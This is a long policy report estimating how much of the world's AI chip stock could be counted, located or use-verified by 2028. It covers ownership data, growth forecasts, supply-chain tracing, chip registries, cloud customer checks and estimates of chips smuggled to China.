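# How much of the world's AI compute could be monitored by 2028, and with what technology

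## What would it mean to monitor AI compute?

AI compute is the computing capacity of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Monitoring it means finding out how many of these chips exist, who owns them, where they are and what they are used for. Governments could use this information to enforce export controls, apply domestic rules to the largest AI models, or check that another country is keeping to an agreement on AI development. The share of the world's compute that could be monitored depends on what counts as monitoring and who does it.

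### Chips, racks and data centres

An AI chip performs many simple arithmetic operations in parallel. The most common kind, the graphics processing unit (GPU), was first made for drawing images on screens. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, called TPUs and Trainium respectively. Operators fit several chips into a server and stack servers into racks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, compares the racks to fridges in size. One rack-scale system can cost more than $3 million, according to a 2026 report on automated AI research from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank.

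Racks fill the halls of data centres. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as a single AI data centre if they have a common owner or operator, run AI hardware and stand near each other, as a rule of thumb within 10 km. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest, will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, occupy a plot larger than 450 football pitches and cost $32 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Less than half of the power at such a site goes to the chips, and cooling takes much of the rest.

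Training produces a model by having chips process vast amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, its weights, until it performs well. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a chatbot user's question. One copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips for inference, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) noted in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, but a popular service needs thousands. They cite estimates from around 2021 in which Nvidia put inference at 80 to 90% of the work and Amazon's cloud division put it at 90%, though the balance may have shifted since. The same chips can do either job, so a monitor can't tell which one they are doing just from their presence in a building.

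Both jobs use the same unit, the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A training run's size is measured in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up chips of different makes by converting them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (a low precision now common in AI work) by the H100's rate. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI concedes that this is an imperfect proxy because chips in use do not always match their specifications.

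The two measures connect through simple arithmetic. An H100 has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. Imagine a data centre with 20,000 of them, and assume that a training run achieves 40% of peak speed:

20,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 = 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

At that rate a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes a little over six million seconds, or about 72 days.

### Why hardware is the handle

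Proposals for monitoring AI focus on compute because models are hard to inspect directly. Current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are too weak for outsiders to use this way, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, and even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own systems. Sastry and colleagues gave the argument for compute its standard form, though they credit T. Hwang with an early version in 2018. They compare compute with the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) and find that it has four useful properties.

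AI compute is detectable. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the 20,000 chips in the example draw more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage or cooling. A load of that size needs a grid connection, permits and a large building. Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can deny others access to it, and computing time taken by one user is unavailable to another. Once data or algorithms are published, however, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their specifications, whereas there is no comparable measure of talent.

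The last property is that few firms make the hardware. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data centre GPU design when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A monitor can therefore start at a few factories and track the chips from there.

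All of this makes chips easier to monitor than code, but they may still be hard to monitor. Sastry and colleagues warn that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility, and that developers might learn to spread one training run over many smaller sites. FLOP is also an imperfect measure of a model's capability. The Institute for Progress reports that training may be becoming at least ten times more efficient each year, in which case the same amount of compute would produce a more capable model every year.

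### Counted, located, use-verified

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats finding AI compute and checking its use as separate problems with separate tools. Adding a more basic step, knowing that the chips exist, gives three levels of monitoring. Compute is *counted* if the monitor knows that it exists and who owns it, *located* if the monitor has also checked its physical site, and *use-verified* if the monitor can also check what it is running.

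Return to the imagined data centre, and suppose that its owner has accepted a limit: no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

A chip count alone is like a sales record. It can show that a company bought 20,000 H100s, but not whether they are running or who is using them. The chips may be running in the company's data centers, still in crates because delivered chips can take time to come online, or resold to a buyer abroad. Epoch AI notes in its data on chip ownership that most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they use, and it estimates those developers' compute use in a separate dataset. A count does set an upper limit on how much computation is possible in a given time. Even at full theoretical speed, 20,000 H100s need 29 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

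To locate the compute, the monitor establishes that the 20,000 chips are at a particular address, for example through an inspection or a signal from the chips. If it keeps watching, it can notice when they are moved. It still cannot tell whether they are being used for a forbidden training run or ten weeks of chatbot traffic.

Use verification closes that gap, and it can be more or less complete. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The owner keeps a register of what its chips have done, the monitor tests whether the register is accurate, and the two then work out whether enough chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. In the example, the site has about 175 million chip-hours in a year and the forbidden run needs about 35 million, so the monitor would have to account for more than 80% of the year's chip-hours to rule out a single such run. If the monitor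 could account for only half, the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for two runs.

The share of the world's AI compute that counts as monitored can range from most of it to none, depending on the level of monitoring required. As of late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, customers had received roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, and the 13 large US sites in its public database held about 15% of that total. Epoch AI was therefore monitoring most of the world's compute if an estimate of sales is enough, about 15% if the monitor must know where the chips are, and none if it must know what they were running. Even "most" is generous, because Epoch AI infers sales largely from revenue, prices and press reports, and its ranges for particular chips typically span a factor of two. The database has since grown to 99 sites, which raises the share of compute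 whose location is known, but it still doesn't show what the chips are running.

### Who is looking

The owner of the imagined data centre knows which chips it has and can log the jobs they run. An owner that rents chips to other companies may know much less about what its tenants compute, and monitoring tenants more closely raises privacy concerns. The owner's government can demand the logs and send inspectors. The Institute for Progress thinks domestic enforcement may be feasible today without new technology, because a company that lies to its own government risks legal action.

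Public researchers have no such powers. Epoch AI finds sites through news, company announcements, third-party databases and social media, then uses satellite images and permits to model their power capacity and compute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on what companies publish and as one of several methods for supporting future agreements. These images can show a building and its cooling equipment, but not the workload.

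Monitoring is hardest for a rival state that trusts neither the owner nor the owner's government, because the two may work together to deceive it. Scher and Thiergart consider this case, in which the adversary is a well-resourced state that wants to cheat. Much of the evidence that would satisfy a domestic regulator then loses its value. The register may be forged. A chip can sign a statement about its location with a secret key, but a state that physically possesses the chip may be able to extract the key and sign false statements. Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, lets two parties run agreed code on each other's private data, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board concludes that it is unlikely to withstand every state-level attacker. The Board adds that several countries would need to audit the hardware and software jointly to satisfy themselves that nobody had built in a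 secret back door.

So the owner of 20,000 chips can verify how they are used, a researcher with a satellite image can locate them, and a rival state may know little more than that a large building could plausibly hold that many. Giving inspectors access would change this faster than new technology would. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if the inspected state let them in.

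A rival state could inspect every declared site and verify every chip on the other side's list, yet still not know what share of that country's compute the list covers. The Institute for Progress says technical verification first requires high confidence that the other party has no large unreported data centres, and it urges US intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign compute without the other side's cooperation.

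### Why 2028

The Institute for Progress has collected statements from leaders of AI companies suggesting that AI research could be automated by around 2028, meaning that AI systems would develop their own successors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one to two years from building its next generation autonomously. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called for tools to control the pace of this automation.

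In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had met an interim goal, an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and was making strong progress towards its March 2028 target. Fortune (2026) explained that the system due then would set its own research questions. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) estimated at least a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

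These are the goals and guesses of people whose companies are trying to make this happen. Clark's evidence is mostly about engineering, and he is less sure that AI can supply the ideas. In OpenAI's own data, high-level planning was still a minimal part of its agents' output, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A simple extrapolation by the research organisation METR, cited by the Institute for Progress, projects that more than 99% of AI research tasks will be automated by 2032. Even if the forecasts are quite doubtful, 2028 is still a reasonable planning date, because a monitoring system that arrives after the event would be of little use.

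The other reason is the time it takes to change hardware. Experts who advised the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed about whether chips could have verification features that would work between rival states. The optimists expected production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists thought it impossible. Even on the optimists' schedule, a chip redesign that began now, in December 2026, would reach the market only at the end of 2028. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of add-on, a secure processor for existing chips, in under two years. OpenAI's target falls nine months before the end of 2028, and any monitoring in place by then would have to work mainly with chips that already exist or are well advanced in design.

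## How much AI compute is there, who owns it, and how much is expected by 2028?

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). People still cite an older total of just over 15 million, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Any such total needs a date, because the stock tripled during 2025.

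Some of those chips were still waiting to be installed. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the typical delay is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract retired chips, but this probably makes little difference because most of the chips were sold recently.

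### Counting chips from company accounts

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold from the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware. It uses Nvidia's remarks to investors to divide that revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by an estimated price. The prices are a weak point, with Epoch AI's 2025 estimates ranging from $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 or the similar H200.

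Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given figures that allow a rare check on Epoch AI's estimates. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The totals are close, but a Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so Huang's figures, if correct, would add a little under a million H100-equivalents to Epoch AI's estimate.

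The evidence is weaker for other chipmakers. Epoch AI estimates how many TPUs Google has by dividing its estimated payments to Broadcom, its manufacturing partner, by a chip price estimated from the cost of the parts. It puts Google's TPU stock at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Epoch AI is least confident in its figures for Amazon, although Amazon has disclosed some Trainium volumes. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates, and in its notes in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* it describes the ranges on Huawei's unit counts as "relatively unprincipled".

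Epoch AI also has to infer who owns the chips. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with each company's capital spending. This comparison led it to raise Meta's share of Nvidia's data centre revenue from about 11%, the 2024 figure, to about 13%. At 11%, Nvidia hardware would have become a smaller part of Meta's spending in 2025, which Epoch AI found implausible during a building boom.

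### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that the five US hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5%, less than any one of the top US hyperscalers.

One 2026 paper that uses this dataset reports 20.2 million "chips", of which 15.7 million have a named owner, 1.12 million are with Chinese customers and 3.36 million are with others. The unit must be H100-equivalents, because the figure for China is close to Epoch AI's count in that unit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* lists Epoch AI's counts for each chip model in China, and they add up to about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, or 3.2 million physical chips. Nearly half of those physical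 chips are H20s, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules, and each one counts as only 0.15 of an H100.

The 3.36 million that belong to "others" are three times what Chinese customers own. Most are Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI has no comprehensive breakdown of who owns them. So public data isn't enough to identify the owners of about a sixth of the world's AI compute, even for counting, the easiest level of monitoring. Nvidia and its distributors presumably know much more.

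For use rather than ownership, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
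| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million |

These add up to about 6 million, or 38% to 51% of what was running. Much of the rest goes to smaller AI developers and to systems that choose ads and posts for people's feeds. A monitor tracking OpenAI's work would also need records from the companies it rents from, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. A data centre's user can also change while its owner stays the same. Epoch AI notes that in 2026 xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic.

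### What the ownership figures leave out

Epoch AI does not estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China. Because its totals start from Nvidia's revenue, those chips are probably in the world total, but under the wrong owner. Epoch AI also counts rented compute under the company that owns the chips, so compute that a Chinese developer rents from a cloud provider in Malaysia is not included in China's figure. It also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves and those of several Chinese designers, though these gaps are smaller.

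ChinaTalk tried to fill in the Chinese part. Its estimate shows how much depends on the definition:

| What counts as China's compute | H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.2 million | 6% |
| Also smuggled chips and those of smaller Chinese makers | 1.8 million | 9% |
| Also compute rented abroad | 2.8 million | 14% |

The last row has a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The rented part, about a million H100-equivalents, is the least certain. ChinaTalk asked all four major US cloud providers how much of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute China's AI models would need, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten.

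### Where the chips are

Nobody has published a good breakdown of AI compute by the country where it is located. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't cover location, and ownership is an unreliable guide to it because US hyperscalers often build abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the quantitative part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts Europe at roughly 5% of global AI compute and China at about 11%, both measured in electrical power. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Chinese one comes from Epoch AI's data on owners and the European one from estimates of compute located in Europe. For 2031, the forecast projects slightly under 70% for the United States, 15% for China, 5% for Europe and 11% for everywhere else.

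US companies run a larger share of the world's compute than the locations of data centres suggest. By one count, they operate 48% of data centre projects outside the United States, weighted by investment. The US government therefore has some legal power over a large part of the compute abroad, though the host countries control the buildings.

A compute cluster can be located in one country, owned by a company from a second and used by a company from a third. The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's figure for rented compute is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves the Chinese company ByteDance and the American company Oracle. If Oracle owns the chips, this is an American-owned cluster in Malaysia with a Chinese user.

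### Forecasts for the end of 2028

The *New York Times* published the most widely read forecast in July 2026. According to an excerpt in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, the world had about 20 million AI chips, and that number would double roughly every nine months to reach about 200 million by the end of 2028. The reporters credited the 20 million figure to Epoch AI and drew on several research groups for the whole article.

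The forecast seems to use the wrong starting date. Doubling every nine months turns 20 million H100-equivalents into about 190 million between July 2026 and December 2028, so the forecast treats 20 million as the stock in mid-2026. But 20 million is Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025. Starting from then, the stock would double four times by December 2028, reaching 320 million.

The nine-month rate itself has good support, though for a slightly different quantity. In October 2026, Josh You and Isabel Juniewicz, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the compute sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. That is a growth rate for sales, and the stock is the sum of past sales. Since the stock tripled to 20 million during 2025, about 13 million of it must have been sold that year. Growth of 2.5 times a year then gives:

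2026: 33 million sold, for a stock of 53 million
2027: 83 million sold, for a stock of 137 million
2028: 208 million sold, for a stock of 345 million

The figure for 2026 looks about right. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents this year, and found that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second. Jason Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year, close to the 2.7-fold growth of the stock in this calculation.

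It is much less certain that sales can keep growing at that rate for two more years. Based on the supply of memory chips, Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's output will rise from 23 million to nearly 100 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, slightly more than doubling each year. If the whole industry kept the same pace after 2026, the stock would reach about 265 million.

Europe 2031 forecasts power instead of chips. It projects that AI data centre capacity will grow from 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 by 2031, with annual growth slowing from 2.2 times to 1.25 times. If growth slows smoothly, capacity will be about seven times its starting level by the end of 2028. Newer chips also do more work per watt. OpenAI's compute grew by about a third more each year than its power supply. If the same holds worldwide, a sevenfold rise in power means about 330 million H100-equivalents,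 which is near the top of the range of compute forecasts even though the power forecast sounds cautious.

| Assumption | Stock at end of 2028 (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Spending stops growing after 2026 | 150 million |
| *New York Times* forecast | 200 million |
| Sales grow at the pace Epoch AI projects for Nvidia | 265 million |
| Stock doubles every nine months from end of 2025 | 320 million |
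| Europe 2031's power forecast, converted | 330 million |
| Sales keep growing 2.5 times a year | 345 million |

The lowest row assumes that companies spend the same amount each year from 2026 and that chips keep becoming about 30% more cost-effective annually. A reasonable planning range is 150 to 350 million, centered near 250 million.

A lack of money could be the first thing to slow the growth of AI compute. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that rapid growth will continue after that. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page included a projection that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on reserves, borrow or find outside investors.

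The supply chain is also under strain. Europe 2031 expects the main limit to be the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. It estimates that about 700 of them will exist by 2031 and that half their capacity could produce 390 to 430 gigawatts of AI compute from 2026 onwards, not far above its own forecast. Memory is also short, and Nvidia is reducing the memory in next year's flagship chip because of cost and supply. Local protests could delay the construction of data centres. Sales have not clearly slowed so far. Epoch AI found hints of a slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

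On any of these paths, most of the compute that will exist at the end of 2028 has yet to be sold. Chips shipped in 2027 and 2028 would make up about 65% of it if spending stays flat, 80% in the 265 million case and 85% if sales keep growing 2.5 times a year. A rule that applied only to chips sold from January 2027 would therefore still cover most of the compute at the end of 2028. If the rule started in January 2028 instead, it would cover only about half in the 265 million case, and much of that half would be delivered too late in the year to be running by December.

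### China's share in 2028

China's share of the stock depends mainly on how many advanced chips it can make or import. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's leading chip designer, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so they amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will produce.

The immediate obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half of the 1.5 million use a slower kind of memory, so they are suited to fewer tasks.

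With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI also tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as domestic suppliers provide. Huawei's output would then reach 11 million, but the memory would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI calls implausible.

Based on these figures, Chinese companies would own roughly 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028 if they could import no more chips: 1.2 million from before 2026, 0.9 million from Huawei in 2026, and perhaps 1.5 million from Huawei in the following two years. That is a little over 1% of a world stock of 265 million, or less than 3% if doubled to allow for other Chinese designers. Even in the extreme smuggling case, China's share would be about 5%, the same as today.

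Other forecasters expect China's share to rise. Europe 2031 projects that China's share of the electrical power used for AI will grow from about 11% now to 15% by 2031, in line with forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Part of the gap between this forecast and Epoch AI's production figures comes from measuring power instead of compute, since Chinese chips need more power for the same computation. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia draws 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.1 kilowatts across the data centres that OpenAI uses. The choice of unit doesn't explain the whole gap, though. At today's ratio between China's share of power and its share of compute, 15% of the world's AI power would still be 6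 or 7% of its compute, well above what Epoch AI's production figures imply.

Timing may explain some of the rest. People familiar with the plans told the *Wall Street Journal* that Chinese chipmakers aim to make more than 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030, up from roughly 30,000 in 2025, and much of that growth would come after 2028. The newspaper also cited Bernstein analysts, who put China's AI computing power at 14% of the US level in 2025 and expected it to remain far behind through 2030. China's position is somewhat better for answering users' requests, which often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 3% of Nvidia's instead of 1%.

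US export policy could increase China's computing power faster than Huawei can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million H200s exported to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch AI reported in April that Nvidia was preparing to sell the H200 there, but ChinaTalk described the orders as unconfirmed and in regulatory limbo. Sales of 3 million would nearly double the 3.5 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies would otherwise own. Nvidia would also have a record of the buyers, which it does not have for Huawei's chips.

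## Can AI chips be followed from the factory to their owners and renters?

Nvidia's list of buyers is one of many records that a monitor could use to trace a chip. The earliest come from the factory's suppliers, and the last from the cloud company that rents out the chip. A monitor who could compare them all would know much more than researchers who make estimates from revenue, but the records become less reliable as the chip gets further from the factory.

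### From lithography machine to data centre

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, count the firms that make advanced chips and their components. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how the chips are then sold. Outside China, the steps look roughly like this:

| Step | Firms | Record a monitor could check |
|---|---|---|
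| Lithography machines | ASML only, for the most advanced type | Machines sold and where they stand |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC makes almost all | Silicon wafers processed for each chip designer |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory stacks sold to each customer |
| Packaging (joining processor and memory) | TSMC dominates | Finished chips and their serial numbers |
| Server assembly | Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte, HPE and others | Chips received and servers shipped |
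| Distribution and resale | Three major distributors, many small resellers | Invoices, customs filings, shipping documents |
| Data centre | Hundreds of large sites | Delivery logs and rack inventories |

The records from the first four steps can be checked against one another. If each chip of a certain model needs eight stacks of memory, and the memory makers sold eight million stacks for that model, there can be at most a million chips, whatever the designer's own records show. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes an outsider's version of this check, which estimates how much wafer, packaging and memory supply Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. A government could ask the suppliers for the actual figures. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, already requires chip factories to report every quarter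 on some of the designers they work for.

Chips are harder to follow once they have been assembled into servers. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia or a server builder, but others buy from a reseller that bought from a distributor. The researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that each sale is another opportunity for smuggling. US law does not hold Nvidia or a server builder responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless the company knew that the reseller meant to divert them. Avellar and Grunewald think that following every chip through these sales is not feasible, and suggest tracing a random sample through the paperwork instead. They consider even this a weak check on its own, since companies can forge documents.

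### How a registry would work

Sastry and colleagues proposed an international registry in which each AI chip has a unique identifier, added during production, and every producer, seller and reseller reports transfers. Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), would also record each chip's declared use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the companies involved are "fully capable" of reporting their sales. As examples of similar tracking in other industries, Wasil and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), cite nuclear material and a US law on tracing prescription drugs down to the individual package.

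The registry's main use would be to compare production with declared stocks. Imagine that factories report making 1,000,000 chips of one model in a year. At the end of the year, owners declare that they hold 960,000 and have scrapped 15,000:

1,000,000 − 960,000 − 15,000 = 25,000

The gap shows that at least one of the three figures is wrong or incomplete, but it doesn't prove that any chips were smuggled. Some of the 25,000 chips may be on ships or in warehouses, and some owners may have reported late. A second count a few months later would help, because chips in transit should have arrived by then. The gap also doesn't show whether the chips are together. In one building, 25,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days, but they would be much less useful spread over 500 offices.

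An inspector should also question the number of chips reported scrapped. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US computing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, owners of a million chips would replace about 4,500 in the first year, not the 15,000 reported scrapped. The extra 10,500 may have an innocent explanation, such as a bad production batch, but a false scrap report would be an easy way to remove chips from the records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty, suggests that governments buy broken chips cheaply so that officials can certify the chips' destruction.

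Owners could declare chips they no longer have, so even a gap of zero would not prove that every chip is accounted for. Spot checks can catch these false declarations. If 1% of the 960,000 declared chips are missing, an inspector who picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If only 0.1% are missing, the inspector needs to check about 3,000 chips for the same chance.

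This arithmetic only works if inspectors can tell real chips from fakes. Compliance staff at Super Micro logged 2,107 servers in one count in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). US prosecutors allege that the staff saw non-working dummies and that the real servers were already in China.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The 50,000 missing chips amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI includes them in its evidence on smuggling, but its model allows that none of them may have gone to China.

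### From owner to renter

Even a perfect registry would list only who owns each chip. A monitor needs the cloud company's records to find out who is using rented compute.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of what those records could show. To bill its customers, a cloud company must know how many chips each one rents and for how long. It also has basic technical data on how the hardware is running. Heim and colleagues argue that this information is probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference and to estimate how much compute a customer has used, without looking at the customer's code or data. It would not reveal what data a customer trained a model on, or whether they had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

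Avellar and Grunewald would estimate a customer's compute with the same arithmetic as for a training run. A customer who rents 5,000 H100s for 30 days and runs them at 40% of peak speed uses about 10²⁵ FLOP. If the cloud company can't measure the percentage of peak speed, it can assume a typical value or infer one from power use. A customer who rented this much from each of ten companies would use about 10²⁶ FLOP in total, but each company would see only a tenth of it. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think cloud companies would need to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

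A cloud bill may not show who is behind an account. An identity check would add the customer's registration number, its owners and parent company, its directors and what it plans to do with the compute. The cloud company would then compare the names with government lists of restricted buyers. This should stop a restricted company from renting under its own name or through a subsidiary that appears in public records. It is less likely to stop a front company with a plausible business, and it can't show what a customer does afterward.

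The US has been slow to regulate this. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, called for cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The government proposed a regulation in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later, and ChinaTalk was still calling for the regulation in April 2026. Heim and colleagues also wanted the rules to cover domestic customers who use very large amounts of compute. They wanted to include companies that use their own data centres too, since a developer could otherwise avoid the rules by not counting itself as a customer.

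A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To comply, data centre operators will have to know who owns their customers, which should improve identity records. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt, but the exporter must report those sales, which also creates a record.

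### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

Tavenner mentions an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. This is close to Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1.1 million. Because many of the chips were newer and more powerful than the H100, they amount to about 660,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

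To reach its estimate, Epoch AI first added up the smuggling cases that prosecutors and journalists had uncovered, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and the Megaspeed case (111,000) make up almost 90% of that computing power. The other cases range from 6 to about 10,000 chips. Epoch AI then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and increased it to allow for undiscovered smuggling.

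The size of that increase is mostly a guess. Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10 to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known cases involved 200,000 H100-equivalents, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at a rate of 10%.

Epoch AI's second method starts from the black market in China. It multiplies the estimated number of sellers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the estimated number of chips each one sells in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. It then adds chips for buyers who don't use these sellers. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method. The final estimate is a weighted average of the two.

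| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years, with 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 chips | 378,000 chips (191,000–1.0 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 chips | 280,000 chips | 466,000 chips (211,000–1.1 million) |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the result of CNAS (2025) and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. CNAS, a US think tank, built its model from news reports and online listings. A single case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of the Super Micro case.

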